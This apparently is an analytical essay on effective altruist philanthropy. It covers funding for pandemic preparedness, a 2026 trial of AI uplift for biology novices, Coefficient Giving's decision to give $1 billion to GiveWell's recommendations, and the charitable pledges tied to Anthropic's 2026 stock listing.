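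Governments spend far more on health security than effective altruist donors do. According to Millett and Snyder-Beattie, the US government expected to spend almost $13 billion on it in 2017. That is 200 times what Coefficient Giving committed to biosecurity in 2025. The World Bank estimated that bringing all the world's health systems up to minimum standards would cost another $1.9–3.4 billion a year for five years. The Gates Foundation also helped launch a coalition in 2017 to develop vaccines against epidemic diseases, with roughly half a billion dollars from governments and foundations.

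The claim of neglect is more convincing when it is limited to the worst pandemics. 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* reports that projects to reduce catastrophic biological risk receive a relatively small share of health security money, and that few people in the wider field work specifically on engineered pandemics. International oversight is also limited. When Millett and Snyder-Beattie wrote, the unit that supported the treaty against biological weapons had three staff and cost less than $1 million a year. The equivalent body for chemical weapons had a budget of about $77 million.

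How neglected pandemic preparedness looks depends on how much ordinary health spending would help in a worst-case pandemic. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that stronger health systems would reduce extinction risk by 1% and ordinary pandemics by 20%. If each dollar of the existing $13 billion in health security spending is likewise a twentieth as useful against extinction as against ordinary pandemics, the total counts as about $650 million. An extra $150 million would then be a 23% increase instead of about 1%. This adjustment is crude, but it shows why donors who want to prevent extinction see a funding gap that donors concerned with ordinary outbreaks may not.

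COVID-19 weakened the case that governments ignore pandemics, because governments spent enormous sums on vaccines. Thorstad describes the result as the first time a new vaccine had ended an ongoing global pandemic. But money spent during an emergency doesn't necessarily prepare anyone for the next one. Berger complains that governments have largely failed to make the reforms needed to prepare, and a better vaccine programme would do only part of what his biosecurity team wants.

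The pandemic also gave both sides new evidence about the danger. Thorstad doubts that anyone thinks 10,000 repeats of COVID-19 would produce even one existential catastrophe. A reader objected that the proper comparison is with 10,000 different pandemics, some far deadlier.

### AI and biological risk

Few groups have wanted to kill people on a huge scale, and those few have lacked the skill. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, for example, tried to make an anthrax weapon in the 1990s and failed. Donors worry that AI will supply the missing expertise. AI systems might also help experts design pathogens that don't exist in nature, or one day use biotechnology to cause harm themselves. These concerns are a large part of why Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team was looking to "spend more and spend faster", in the words of the announcement of its 2026 funding round.

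The best AI models outperform experts on written tests of biology. The most direct evidence on whether this helps beginners in a laboratory comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had eight weeks to work through tasks similar to those needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence, and nobody taught them the techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

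| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, though the second came close (p = 0.059). The AI group got further on average, with more of its members reaching 21 of the 22 steps tracked. When the researchers pooled the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The lack of an effect on the main outcome surprised many experts, according to METR (2026), whose staff include one of the trial's senior researchers.

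The trial can't rule out a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, but so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It also provides little evidence about skilled users, because the participants were beginners with four hours of training in how to use AI. On the other hand, the researchers supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, and the companies' safety filters were off. A real attacker would have to obtain the laboratory and materials and get past the filters.

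Another limitation is that the models date from mid-2025, and AI has improved a great deal since then. Hong and colleagues say the results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a future trial instead found AI made beginners five times as successful, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely.

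Before the trial, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the existing studies, found many of them speculative or weak in method, and concluded that the AI models of the time posed no immediate risk. The trial's results fit that conclusion fairly well for beginners using 2025 models. Donors who are increasing their spending now are betting on what later models will do. They may not want to wait for a trial that shows a large effect, because stockpiling respirators takes much longer than releasing a new model.

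Coefficient Giving is also paying for better evidence on whether AI can help experts make new and dangerous pathogens. In 2026 it requested tests credible enough that a bad result would "unambiguously prompt action". Other grants fund safeguards, such as filters that stop AI models from assisting an attacker and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Founders Pledge recommends two organisations that work on such problems, IBBIS and SecureBio, in *Our biosecurity and pandemic prevention strategy in a nutshell*.

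### Why AI safety gets more

Coefficient Giving committed more than five times as much to AI safety as to biosecurity in both 2024 and 2025. Both programmes have since grown at a similar rate, so the gap has not closed. The Survival and Flourishing Fund split its money less evenly, giving about 7% to biosecurity in 2025.

Pandemic preparedness gets less than AI safety partly because many of these donors think AI is the larger danger. Ord estimates that AI is about three times as likely as engineered pandemics to cause an existential catastrophe. If returns in both fields are logarithmic, and a 1% increase in spending removes the same fraction of either risk, the best split gives AI about three times as much money. With $1 billion for AI safety, biosecurity would then get about $300 million. At its pace up to September, Coefficient Giving would commit roughly $200 million to biosecurity in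 2026. Ord's estimates alone would therefore justify a large gap, though a somewhat smaller one than exists. If government spending on health security is also counted, the best split gives AI a larger share of the philanthropic money.

The prospect of early transformative AI also makes Coefficient Giving's AI work in particular more urgent. Some people in biosecurity accept that their own work could matter less once such AI arrives, because a well-behaved AI might take over defence against pathogens and a hostile one would be a greater threat than any pathogen. They still want defences in place before then, because AI may make attacks easier well before it makes protection cheap.

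The field is also short of people. By one estimate from Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team, about 160 people work full-time on existential risks from biology. Coefficient Giving has too few grantmakers, which limits its grants in both biosecurity and AI. These shortages explain why a budget can't grow immediately, but they don't show that the next dollar does more good in AI safety.

The split between pandemic preparedness and AI safety also depends partly on how funders label their grants. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team pays for filters that stop AI models from helping to build weapons, which another funder could reasonably count as AI safety.

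## The 2026 decision to give $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations

Expectations about AI have increased spending on global health as well as on AI safety. In December 2025 Coefficient Giving committed $175 million to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026. On 23 July 2026 it raised the commitment to $1 billion, almost as much as it had committed to them over the previous decade.

Alexander Berger and Otis Reid, who runs Coefficient Giving's global health and wellbeing work, explain the organisation's decision in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026). Their main reason is that they expect Good Ventures and other funders to have much more to give in the coming years, though the amount depends on the value of "some extremely volatile assets". They don't name the assets, but the largest new fortunes expected among effective altruist donors come from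 AI companies. They give rapid progress in AI as a secondary reason.

A $6.3 million grant from the new commitment pays to add the antibiotic azithromycin to vitamin A campaigns for infants in Burkina Faso. In a large trial, mass treatment with the drug cut child deaths by about 14%. The commitment also funds part of the $212 million that Coefficient Giving is providing for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

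### What a bar of 1,000x means

To pay for this growth, Coefficient Giving lowered its bar for global health grants from about 2,000x to about 1,000x. Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* defines the unit for these figures, CG$1, as the benefit of giving $1 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. It assumes that a 1% rise in income is worth the same to everyone, so a dollar does 100 times as much good for someone who earns $500 a year.

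For health, the organisation looked at studies of how much income people would give up for one more healthy year. Most estimates fell between six months' and ten years' income, or $25,000 to $500,000 for someone on $50,000 a year. It chose to value a healthy year at CG$100,000. At a bar of 1,000x, each dollar granted must do as much good as giving $1,000 to someone on $50,000 a year, which is equivalent to producing one healthy year for every $100.

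Coefficient Giving has published what it would expect from a $100 million fund at the new bar. The old bar required twice as much.

| What $100 million must achieve (any one row is enough) | At 2,000x | At 1,000x |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy life-years gained | 2 million | 1 million |
| Deaths averted under the age of five | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| Deaths averted over the age of five | 64,000 | 32,000 |
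| People whose income rises by 10% for ten years | 4.2 million | 2.1 million |

The most that Coefficient Giving will pay to prevent a young child's death has risen from about $2,500 to about $5,000. Grants that met the old limit do as much good as before, but less cost-effective grants now qualify too.

Older multiples can't be compared directly with current ones because Open Philanthropy used to value a healthy life-year at $50,000. A health grant rated 1,000x at that time cost $50 per life-year, the same as a 2,000x grant today.

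### Converting between the two bars

GiveWell had already lowered its own bar to 6x. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) equates 9x on GiveWell's scale with roughly 2,000x on Coefficient Giving's. If the conversion is linear, 1,000x on Coefficient Giving's scale is about 4.5x on GiveWell's, and the 6x bar is about 1,330x.

GiveWell's weakest grants then buy a healthy life-year for about $75, while Coefficient Giving's buy one for $100. Moving $10 million from Coefficient Giving's weakest grants to GiveWell's would add about 33,000 healthy life-years. The gain shrinks as GiveWell receives more money and lowers its cost-effectiveness bar, and disappears when the two funders' bars are equal. If GiveWell doesn't lower its bar further, Coefficient Giving will consider raising its own or sending GiveWell more money.

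The published inputs allow a rough check of the conversion.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell's unit, doubling one person's consumption for a year | $50,000 × ln 2 | CG$34,700 |
| GiveWell's benchmark of 0.003 units per dollar | 0.003 × 34,700 | 104x |
| Coefficient Giving's greater weight on health | × 1.19 | 124x |
| Differences in how the two judge evidence | × 1.6 | 198x |
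| A GiveWell rating of 9x | × 9 | about 1,790x |

The result is about 10% below 2,000x, and rounding in the benchmark could explain the difference. On these figures, GiveWell's 6x converts to about 1,190x, which is still above Coefficient Giving's bar.

Coefficient Giving values a healthy life-year at CG$100,000, or 2.9 doublings of consumption. GiveWell values it at 2.3 doublings, so Coefficient Giving gives health about 25% more weight. Coefficient Giving estimates that health makes up 77% of the benefit of GiveWell's grants, so the health adjustment is about 19% (25% of 77%).

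The factor of 1.6 is much less certain. In 2022 and 2025, researchers at the two organisations assessed samples of each other's grants. In 2025 they nearly agreed about GiveWell's grants, which Coefficient Giving rated 1.11 times as highly as GiveWell did. But Coefficient Giving rated its own grants about three times as highly as GiveWell did, up from 1.27 times in 2022. It funds more research and policy work, where staff have to guess the chance of success. In one of its examples, a $350,000 grant for a portable scanner that detects lead in paint scores 6,500x. To get that figure, staff had to multiply their estimates of the chances that regulators would approve the device, use it and then get lead out of the paint.

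Coefficient Giving gives both teams' views equal weight. A simple average would multiply the value of GiveWell's grants by 1.06 and the value of Coefficient Giving's by 0.67, a ratio of 1.6. The same method reproduces the factor of 1.18 from the 2022 comparison.

The gap between the bars depends on the revision. The larger factor and a higher estimate of the health share together made GiveWell's grants look 44% better. Under the old conversion, 1,000x would be about 6.5x on GiveWell's scale, so GiveWell's bar of 6x would be slightly too low to attract more money. Coefficient Giving says the margin of error is substantial, and GiveWell puts less weight on such comparisons. Berger and Reid had another reason to lean towards GiveWell, as they suspect they are mildly biased in favour of their own organisation's grants.

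### Why GiveWell's allocation swings so much

Coefficient Giving only halved its bar, but it gave GiveWell nearly six times as much. Berger and Favaloro (2022) explain in *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommended Charities in 2022* why a small change in the bar can have a large effect. The first $10 million for a bed-net charity might achieve 1,100x and the next $10 million 1,000x, because the charity can move on to a district with only slightly less malaria. For research on malaria treatments, the figures might be 2,000x and 500x, because there are few specialists left to hire. Raising the bar from 950x to 1,050x would halve the money for nets and leave the research budget unchanged.

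GiveWell's other donors strengthen the effect. They would pay for many of its best grants anyway, so Coefficient Giving's money mostly adds grants close to GiveWell's cost-effectiveness bar.

| Decision | Coefficient Giving's bar | Money for GiveWell's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | 1,100–1,200x | $350 million for 2022 |
| October 2023 | just over 2,000x | $300 million over three years |
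| December 2025 | about 2,000x | $175 million for 2026 |
| July 2026 | about 1,000x | $1 billion for 2026 |

In 2023 Open Philanthropy raised its bar for global health grants, partly because its assets had fallen by a third since the end of 2021, and partly because it had found more to fund in global catastrophic risks and planned to spend less on health than it had expected.

### Spending now or later

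Berger and Favaloro imagine a funder that can list every grant it might make over the next 50 years. It would rank them by good done per dollar and pay for them from the top until the money ran out. The last grant it could afford would set the same bar for every year. If the funder expects more money later, it can fund grants further down the list, so the bar should fall today as well. No funder has such a list, but a rough model built on the same idea suggested that Open Philanthropy should spend 8–10% of its remaining global health assets each year.

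Other donors' plans matter too. Suppose Coefficient Giving has $1 billion for global health over two years, and other donors will give $100 million this year and $900 million next year. Suppose also that saving one more life costs $5,000 when total spending for the year is $1 billion, and that this cost rises with the square root of spending. The average dollar then does twice as much good as the last dollar. GiveWell's 2025 grants fit this pattern, since it estimated their average at 16x and its bar was 8x.

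| | Total spent this year | Total spent next year | Cost of one more life, this year / next year | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving spends $500 million each year | $600 million | $1.4 billion | $3,900 / $5,900 | 783,000 |
| Coefficient Giving spends $900 million, then $100 million | $1 billion | $1 billion | $5,000 / $5,000 | 800,000 |

Spending early saves 17,000 more lives, because the money saves lives for as little as $3,900 each instead of up to $5,900, but the gain is only about 2%. Coefficient Giving's modelling has given similar results. Karnofsky (2020) reported in *2020 Allocation to GiveWell Top Charities* that a range of spending levels looked almost equally good. He chose the top of the range because Tuna and Moskovitz preferred to spend faster. Berger and Reid cite the same preference in 2026.

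They also want to spend early so that charities are ready for later donors' money. Coefficient Giving is hurrying its AI grants partly for the same reason. GiveWell is already preparing, and its research team grew from 38 people to 79 in two years. It aims to grant at least $2.5 billion for malaria from 2027 through 2032, and in 2027 alone it expects to grant more than $1 billion for everything else.

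Finally, Berger and Reid think that transformative AI, if people handle it safely, could make the world so much richer that global health needs far less philanthropy. Money saved until then would do little good. If a donor invests $1 million at 7% a year, it grows to $1.4 million after five years. Assuming the cost of saving a life stays the same, waiting saves more lives only if the chance that AI will have removed the need by then is below about 29%.

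AI could also make later gifts more valuable. If AI takes over call-centre and software work and brings factories back to rich countries, poor countries may lose jobs and the tax revenue that funds their health systems. A donor who expects this has a reason to hold some money back.

Berger and Reid have different timelines for transformative AI, though they don't say whose are shorter. They also disagree about worldview diversification. Berger sees some extra value in funding GiveWell's safer, better-evidenced grants alongside Coefficient Giving's riskier ones, while Reid thinks the comparison of bars already captures any such benefit. In December they expected GiveWell's recommendations to receive a little over 10% of the organisation's 2026 giving, close to the share set aside for "straightforward charity" in 2018. The new $1 billion is half of the $2 billion that Coefficient Giving was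 on track to give away in 2026, so the old 10% is no longer a limit.

### Objections from other donors

Coefficient Giving's money makes the next gift to GiveWell less valuable. The last dollar does a quarter less good at a bar of 6x than at 8x. Berger and Reid call it "perfectly rational" for some donors to respond by giving elsewhere, but think it would be easy to overreact. GiveWell promises to tell donors if it comes to think they have more effective options. The forum post *GiveWell just announced the biggest grant in its history* argues that giving at 6x is still extremely competitive for an ordinary donor.

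It is also unclear how soon GiveWell will spend an extra gift. The $1 billion was roughly what it then expected to grant in all of 2026, and in its 2025 accounting year it raised $616 million but directed only $427 million. In 2021, however, GiveWell granted money faster than it expected, carrying over about $20 million of Open Philanthropy's money instead of about $110 million. It has also predicted fairly well how growth would affect its bar. In a document from when the bar was 10x, GiveWell recalled having expected a bar of 6x if it raised $1 billion in 2025, and it reached both figures a year late.

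### Relying on volatile assets

The $1 billion target for 2025 dates from GiveWell's *We aim to cost effectively direct around 1 billion annually by 2025* (2021), written when Open Philanthropy planned to give $500 million to GiveWell's recommendations in 2022. The stock market then fell, which cut Open Philanthropy's available assets by about 40%. It gave $350 million in 2022 and returned to about $100 million a year after that. Berger wrote at the time that he felt some responsibility for GiveWell's funding gap, because he thought the talk of $500 million had led some donors to hold off.

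Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) describes the money the organisation expects as the product of three very uncertain numbers: the value of the assets, the share that goes to philanthropy soon, and the share of that philanthropy that goes to global health and wellbeing. If donors hold $100 billion, give away 20% of it and put a quarter of their gifts into this field, the field receives $5 billion. If each number is half as large, the field receives $625 million.

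Coefficient Giving replies that the sum is as likely to be much larger than expected as to be low or zero, and that it can change course later. To test the first part of this reply, the next table uses the two-year example to show how many lives are saved if other donors give less or more next year than the expected $900 million.

| Other donors' gifts next year | $500 million now, $500 million later | $700 million now, $300 million later | $900 million now, $100 million later |
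|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 620,000 | 611,000 | 579,000 |
| $900 million | 783,000 | 796,000 | 800,000 |
| $1.7 billion | 903,000 | 923,000 | 937,000 |
| Average, if all three are equally likely | 769,000 | 777,000 | 772,000 |

Even with this uncertainty, spending early does more good on average. But the moderate surge does better than the large one, because a funder that has spent nearly everything does badly if the other donors don't appear. The example leaves out the benefits of building capacity, which favour a larger surge.

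Berger and Reid described the $1 billion in July as "a one-off surge rather than a new steady state". Four months later, Coefficient Giving committed another $3.5 billion for 2027 and 2028, or $1.75 billion a year. As a result, the charities GiveWell recommends can plan further ahead, though they depend more on a single funder.

### Two linked funders

Coefficient Giving and GiveWell already moved most of the movement's money, and they have close ties. Berger started his career at GiveWell. As of October 2023, GiveWell's chief executive sat on Open Philanthropy's board and Cari Tuna sat on GiveWell's. Both organisations have now lowered their funding bars because they expect new money. If they have misjudged how much is coming, or share a mistaken assumption about what works, no other funder in the movement is large enough to make up for it.

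Coefficient Giving accepts part of this criticism. It wants the field to depend less on any one funder, including itself, partly to reduce groupthink. It also points out that global health has other large funders, such as the Gates Foundation and Wellcome. But for now its $1 billion makes the charities GiveWell recommends more dependent on it.

### Better uses elsewhere

A funder that wants to spend quickly tends to make large grants to organisations that can absorb them, and small charities with untested ideas may lose out. Some critics would rather the money went to those charities, or to evaluators whose methods differ from GiveWell's. Berger and Reid answer that health programmes are easier to scale up than research or advocacy, and that giving through GiveWell takes little of their staff's time. GiveWell's results also show fairly quickly whether a programme is working.

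Donors who worry most about AI might ask why the extra $825 million didn't go to AI safety. The comparison of bars can't be used to compare the two causes, because it covers only global health and wellbeing grants. Coefficient Giving increased its budgets for both in 2026, which reduced the tradeoff, but Good Ventures still can't spend the money it gives for nets on AI research.

### Global health in a world with transformative AI

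In the summer of 2026, Coefficient Giving also invited proposals for work on how global health should prepare for transformative AI. The call, *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI*, offers $10–30 million in total, at most 3% of the $1 billion for GiveWell's recommendations. It excludes work on catastrophic risks, which another fund covers, and projects that only use AI as a tool for health or education.

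In one scenario in the call, AI compresses decades of medical progress into a few years. Slow clinical trials and regulators might then delay new treatments, which might reach poor countries last. Since trial sites and regulatory agencies take years to build, Coefficient Giving would consider funding them before the treatments exist. Other possible projects include a study of how poor countries could raise taxes if AI reduces income from work, and a regular survey of jobs in call centres and software outsourcing. Coefficient Giving also asks how cost-effectiveness estimates should change, for instance by giving health a different weight relative to income, and the answers could eventually change the bar.

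In September the organisation announced a larger effort to find uses for future money. Each of its Launchpad Funds will tackle one problem under a single manager accountable for solving it, like its existing funds for lead exposure and a strep A vaccine. It expects to make at least ten grants of $200,000 to $10 million to develop ideas and three of $10 million to $50 million or more to run funds at scale.

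Applicants must show that their fund could attract and spend at least $100 million, and preferably $300 million, from other donors over the next several years. Coefficient Giving aims to choose the early-stage projects by 15 December 2026 and the larger funds by 1 May 2027.

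## Donations from Anthropic and OpenAI wealth

Much of the new money that Coefficient Giving and GiveWell expect would come from shareholders in AI companies. The largest group works at Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude and listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, about half of its employees take part in a scheme for donating shares, and the company has set aside stock of its own. Its rival OpenAI had not yet listed, but a foundation that owns a large stake in the company has begun making grants.

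### What people at Anthropic have promised

Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October and sold 980 million shares at $83 each in November. At that price, the founders' pledges were worth $112 billion, according to an Associated Press report carried by KSL.

The company's own largest promise is the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. *Investing in the public benefit* (Anthropic, 2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to it, subject to stockholders' approval. The board may add another 2% for every 50% the company's value rises above a baseline. Anthropic had not disclosed the baseline as of October, according to Sultan and Shah's *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*. It now appears to be the offer price, which would put the first threshold at $124.50 a share. The shares traded above that level on 4 December. If the board adds the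 2%, the extra stock would be worth about $43 billion.

Anthropic also matches its employees' gifts of shares, at three for one for longer-serving staff and one for one for those whose offer letters are dated 17 May 2024 or later. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which summarises reporting by TechCrunch, says the company has reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September. TechCrunch estimated that employees may have pledged about $23 billion and that the match could come to about $53 billion. If both estimates are right, staff on the three-for-one terms pledged about two-thirds of the shares.

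The next table shows what each promised donation would be worth at two share prices. The share counts for founders and employees are the reported sums divided by the share price.

| Promise | Shares | Value at $83 (offer price) | Value at $126 (4 December) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges | 1.35 billion | $112 billion | $170 billion |
| Public Benefit Fund | 850 million | $71 billion | $107 billion |
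| Employees' pledges | 240 million | $20 billion | $30 billion |
| Company match | 550 million | $46 billion | $69 billion |

The rows may overlap because the founders are also employees. The rows total about 18% of the company, close to the roughly 20% of shares that Anthropic says will go to public purposes.

These values change quickly. Anthropic's shares closed at just over $97 on their first day (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). They closed below $83 twice in the following week, partly during a wider fall in technology stocks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic cerró su primera semana en bolsa* (2026). They closed at $121.04 on 3 December and traded at $126 the next day, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Climb 4.1%*.

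HSBC's target for Anthropic's share price is $90, which would make the founders' pledges worth about $121 billion. Singular Research's target is $181.90, which would make them worth about $245 billion. Early in 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated the same pledges at about $38 billion.

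### What they have given so far

Only a small part of this stock is known to have gone to charity. Employees donated shares in August, and in October Anthropic matched them with about 28 million non-voting shares. Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* reports that the company valued its match at $2 billion. The employees gave between 9 million and 28 million shares, depending on how many gifts qualified for the three-for-one terms. Together, the gifts and the match were therefore worth $2.7–4 billion and made up less than 2% of the shares in the table. There may have been other gifts, since Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, votes the shares of two charities.

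A completed gift may take years to reach a working charity. Anthropic has partnered with companies such as Daffy that run donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts. The donor puts shares into the account, can't take them back, and later recommends grants from it. US law sets no deadline for those grants.

The founders and employees still own the rest of what they have pledged, and could give less or later than they promised. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe." But he thinks the AI fortunes may be different, because their owners expect both great danger and great benefits from the technology and so have more reason to give quickly.

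Anthropic will keep control of the Public Benefit Fund's shares. It set the fund up as a wholly owned company instead of a charity, which it says will let it choose between different kinds of giving. It has promised not to use the shares for lobbying or political donations. The founders will also have a great deal of influence over the fund. They control a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on key matters, The Straits Times reports in *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The independent Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint and dismiss most of the board.

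Large gifts from staff are unlikely before 2027. Insiders can sell another 303 million shares from 15 December 2026, but many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The founders together sold $1.96 billion of stock in the offering, or about 1.4% of the holdings that their pledges imply.

### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation works on life sciences, the economic effects of AI, community support, and what it calls AI resilience. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs the resilience programme, which covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people.

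The foundation planned to give away $1 billion in 2026 and had announced about $130 million in grants by midyear. The outside forecast of $250 million for AI safety in 2026 is based mostly on these plans, because the foundation had little grant history to extrapolate from.

Berger told Smith that the OpenAI Foundation's and Coefficient Giving's early choices of cause "overlap a bunch." The foundation also hired Jacob Trefethen away from Coefficient Giving to lead its work on using AI to prevent and treat disease. But none of its causes corresponds directly to GiveWell's programmes or to farm animal welfare. If OpenAI's success makes the foundation richer, funding for AI safety and biosecurity would probably increase, but funding for bed nets might not.

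### Ransohoff's estimate

Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, made the most widely quoted forecast of this new giving. In a May 2026 blog post, she called it the third wave of American philanthropy, after those built on industrial and internet fortunes, and estimated that it would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets, mainly from the Anthropic and OpenAI listings. If the owners spent 10% of that each year, their annual giving would be $37 billion. Berger compares this to four or five Gates Foundations but adds that it is less than a tenth of all American philanthropy. It is about 18 times what the effective altruist movement gave in 2025.

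The forecast assumes that the companies keep their value, that shareholders give what they say they intend to, and that they spend the money quickly, though US law requires private foundations to pay out only about 5% of their assets a year. The next table shows how the estimate changes if these assumptions fail.

| Assumption | Assets | Giving per year at 10% | Giving per year at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
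| Ransohoff's estimate | $370 billion | $37 billion | $18.5 billion |
| Half the valuation | $185 billion | $18.5 billion | $9.3 billion |
| Half the valuation, and donors give half of what they intended | $93 billion | $9.3 billion | $4.6 billion |

Halving the valuation is not an extreme assumption. Half of Anthropic's price on 4 December is $63, still more than the $58.90 private investors paid in May. Anthropic has also committed to spending about $901 billion through 2045, so its value depends heavily on future growth.

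Spending 10% a year would also shrink the assets unless they grew at a similar rate. With no growth, the first year's $37 billion would fall to about $24 billion by the fifth year.

Even the lowest figure in the table is more than twice what the movement gave in 2025. But Ransohoff's total covers all AI philanthropy, and effective altruist causes will receive only part of it.

### Which causes these donors favour

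Several of Anthropic's founders have long-standing ties to effective altruism. In 2010, Dario Amodei wrote a guest post for GiveWell's blog about where to give $10,000. As Shultz (2026) recounts in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, Amodei was choosing between a group that treated adults with tuberculosis and one that vaccinated African children. He leaned towards the tuberculosis group because he thought an adult's death was "perhaps 2 or 3 times worse than an infant's death," but later changed his mind.

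Amodei and another co-founder, Jack Clark, have also signed the Giving What We Can pledge. But Amodei said in 2023 that he didn't consider himself an effective altruist, and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, has called the term outdated.

Less is known about the other employees. TechCrunch's interviews with staff and institutions suggest that much of these employees' money will go to AI safety research and to organisations linked to effective altruism. *The New York Times* found that when employees talk about the listing, they most often discuss where to donate. In early 2026 nearly 30 of them registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's AI laboratory combined. They would be less than 1% of the 5,300 employees Anthropic had by November.

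Anthropic's own gifts so far have little to do with the causes in Moore's breakdown. The company has committed $200 million to studying AI's effects on workers and given $50 million to the city of San Francisco. It also pays for fellows to work at nonprofits, and Fortune (2026) reports that at least 400 host organisations will each get $10,000 and free use of Claude. The US Treasury Secretary has said that at least one Anthropic co-founder will donate to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for American children.

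Many of these donors will probably rely on advisers. Coefficient Giving invites people who want to give more than $250,000 a year to join its funds, and it is a favourite of Anthropic executives, according to Smith's article. Longview Philanthropy, the Astralis Foundation and the Effective Institutions Project also advise large donors on AI safety. Cameron Meyer Shorb runs the Wild Animal Initiative, a charity that funds research on the welfare of wild animals. He has met a couple of Anthropic employees but thinks his relationships with advisers may matter more.

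Advisers may therefore have a large effect on the split between causes. Coefficient Giving offers funds for global health and animals as well as AI, so a donor who comes to it because of AI may end up supporting all three. Berger says he doesn't expect the organization to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role."

The effect on the split depends on how much the new donors give and which causes they choose. If Anthropic's employees and the company's match provide $76 billion, as TechCrunch estimates, and 10% of it is spent each year, that would add $7.6 billion a year to the roughly $2 billion the movement gave in 2025. The next table shows how the combined total would be divided if the new donors copied one of three existing patterns.

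| If the new donors gave like... | Global health | Catastrophic risks |
|---|---|---|
| The whole movement in 2025 | $4.8 billion (50%) | $2.9 billion (30%) |
| Coefficient Giving in 2025 | $3.7 billion (38%) | $4.4 billion (46%) |
| The Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025 | $1 billion (10%) | $7.7 billion (80%) |

Global health's share falls from half to a tenth in the last row, even though no charity loses money. Donors who wanted to keep the old split would have to move their own giving towards health. The table leaves out the founders' pledges and the Public Benefit Fund, either of which could be larger than everything in it.

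The share of donations going to AI safety may also stay limited, because groups in the field would struggle to spend $7 billion a year soon, whereas health programmes can expand more easily. GiveDirectly has already raised investment for a supply chain of cheap mobile phones, which poor households need to receive its cash transfers. Peter Singer called the new wealth a "once-in-a-lifetime" chance to reduce extreme poverty.

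### Who pays for scrutiny of AI companies

People who own shares in AI companies may soon pay for much of the outside scrutiny of those companies. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of its models. The new version recommends that AI companies have independent bodies review their safety claims, and requires reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Nonprofits such as METR could do this work.

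Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, led the revision. He has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for potential reviewers. A nonprofit that depends on their donations might be reluctant to publish a damaging review, even if it owns no Anthropic stock and no donor has asked for leniency.

Critics also expect these donors to pass over groups that want AI development to stop. One Effective Altruism Forum user predicted that people in the industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them." Transformer suggests PauseAI, Evitable and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are unlikely to receive much of the money. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, says Coefficient Giving doesn't fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests."

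Elmore's accusation is weak evidence by itself, since a funder can turn down a group for many reasons. Karnofsky's public views are stronger evidence for the general worry. He has argued for work that helps companies reduce risk in ways that "don't slow them down." He may well be right that companies are more likely to adopt such measures, but a donor who follows this advice will not fund a campaign for a pause.

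In *Effective Altruism's big payday*, Stock (2026) argues that utilitarians can easily persuade themselves that what suits them is good for everyone. An Anthropic employee may sincerely believe that the world is safer if Anthropic leads the field. That employee would have both a moral and a financial reason not to fund anything that might hold the company back, and might not be able to tell which reason was stronger.

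Stock also cites a former employee who was asked in his job interview whether he would commit two-thirds of his equity to charity. He said yes but was unsure whether the job depended on his answer. If other applicants had the same experience, the pledges may be a poor guide to how much employees want to give.

Funders have answered some of these charges. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who were early investors in Anthropic, moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not personally profit from it, a spokesperson told *The New York Times*. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but the nonprofit will still have more to give away if Anthropic does well. The couple have not named the nonprofit, so outsiders can't check what it funds.

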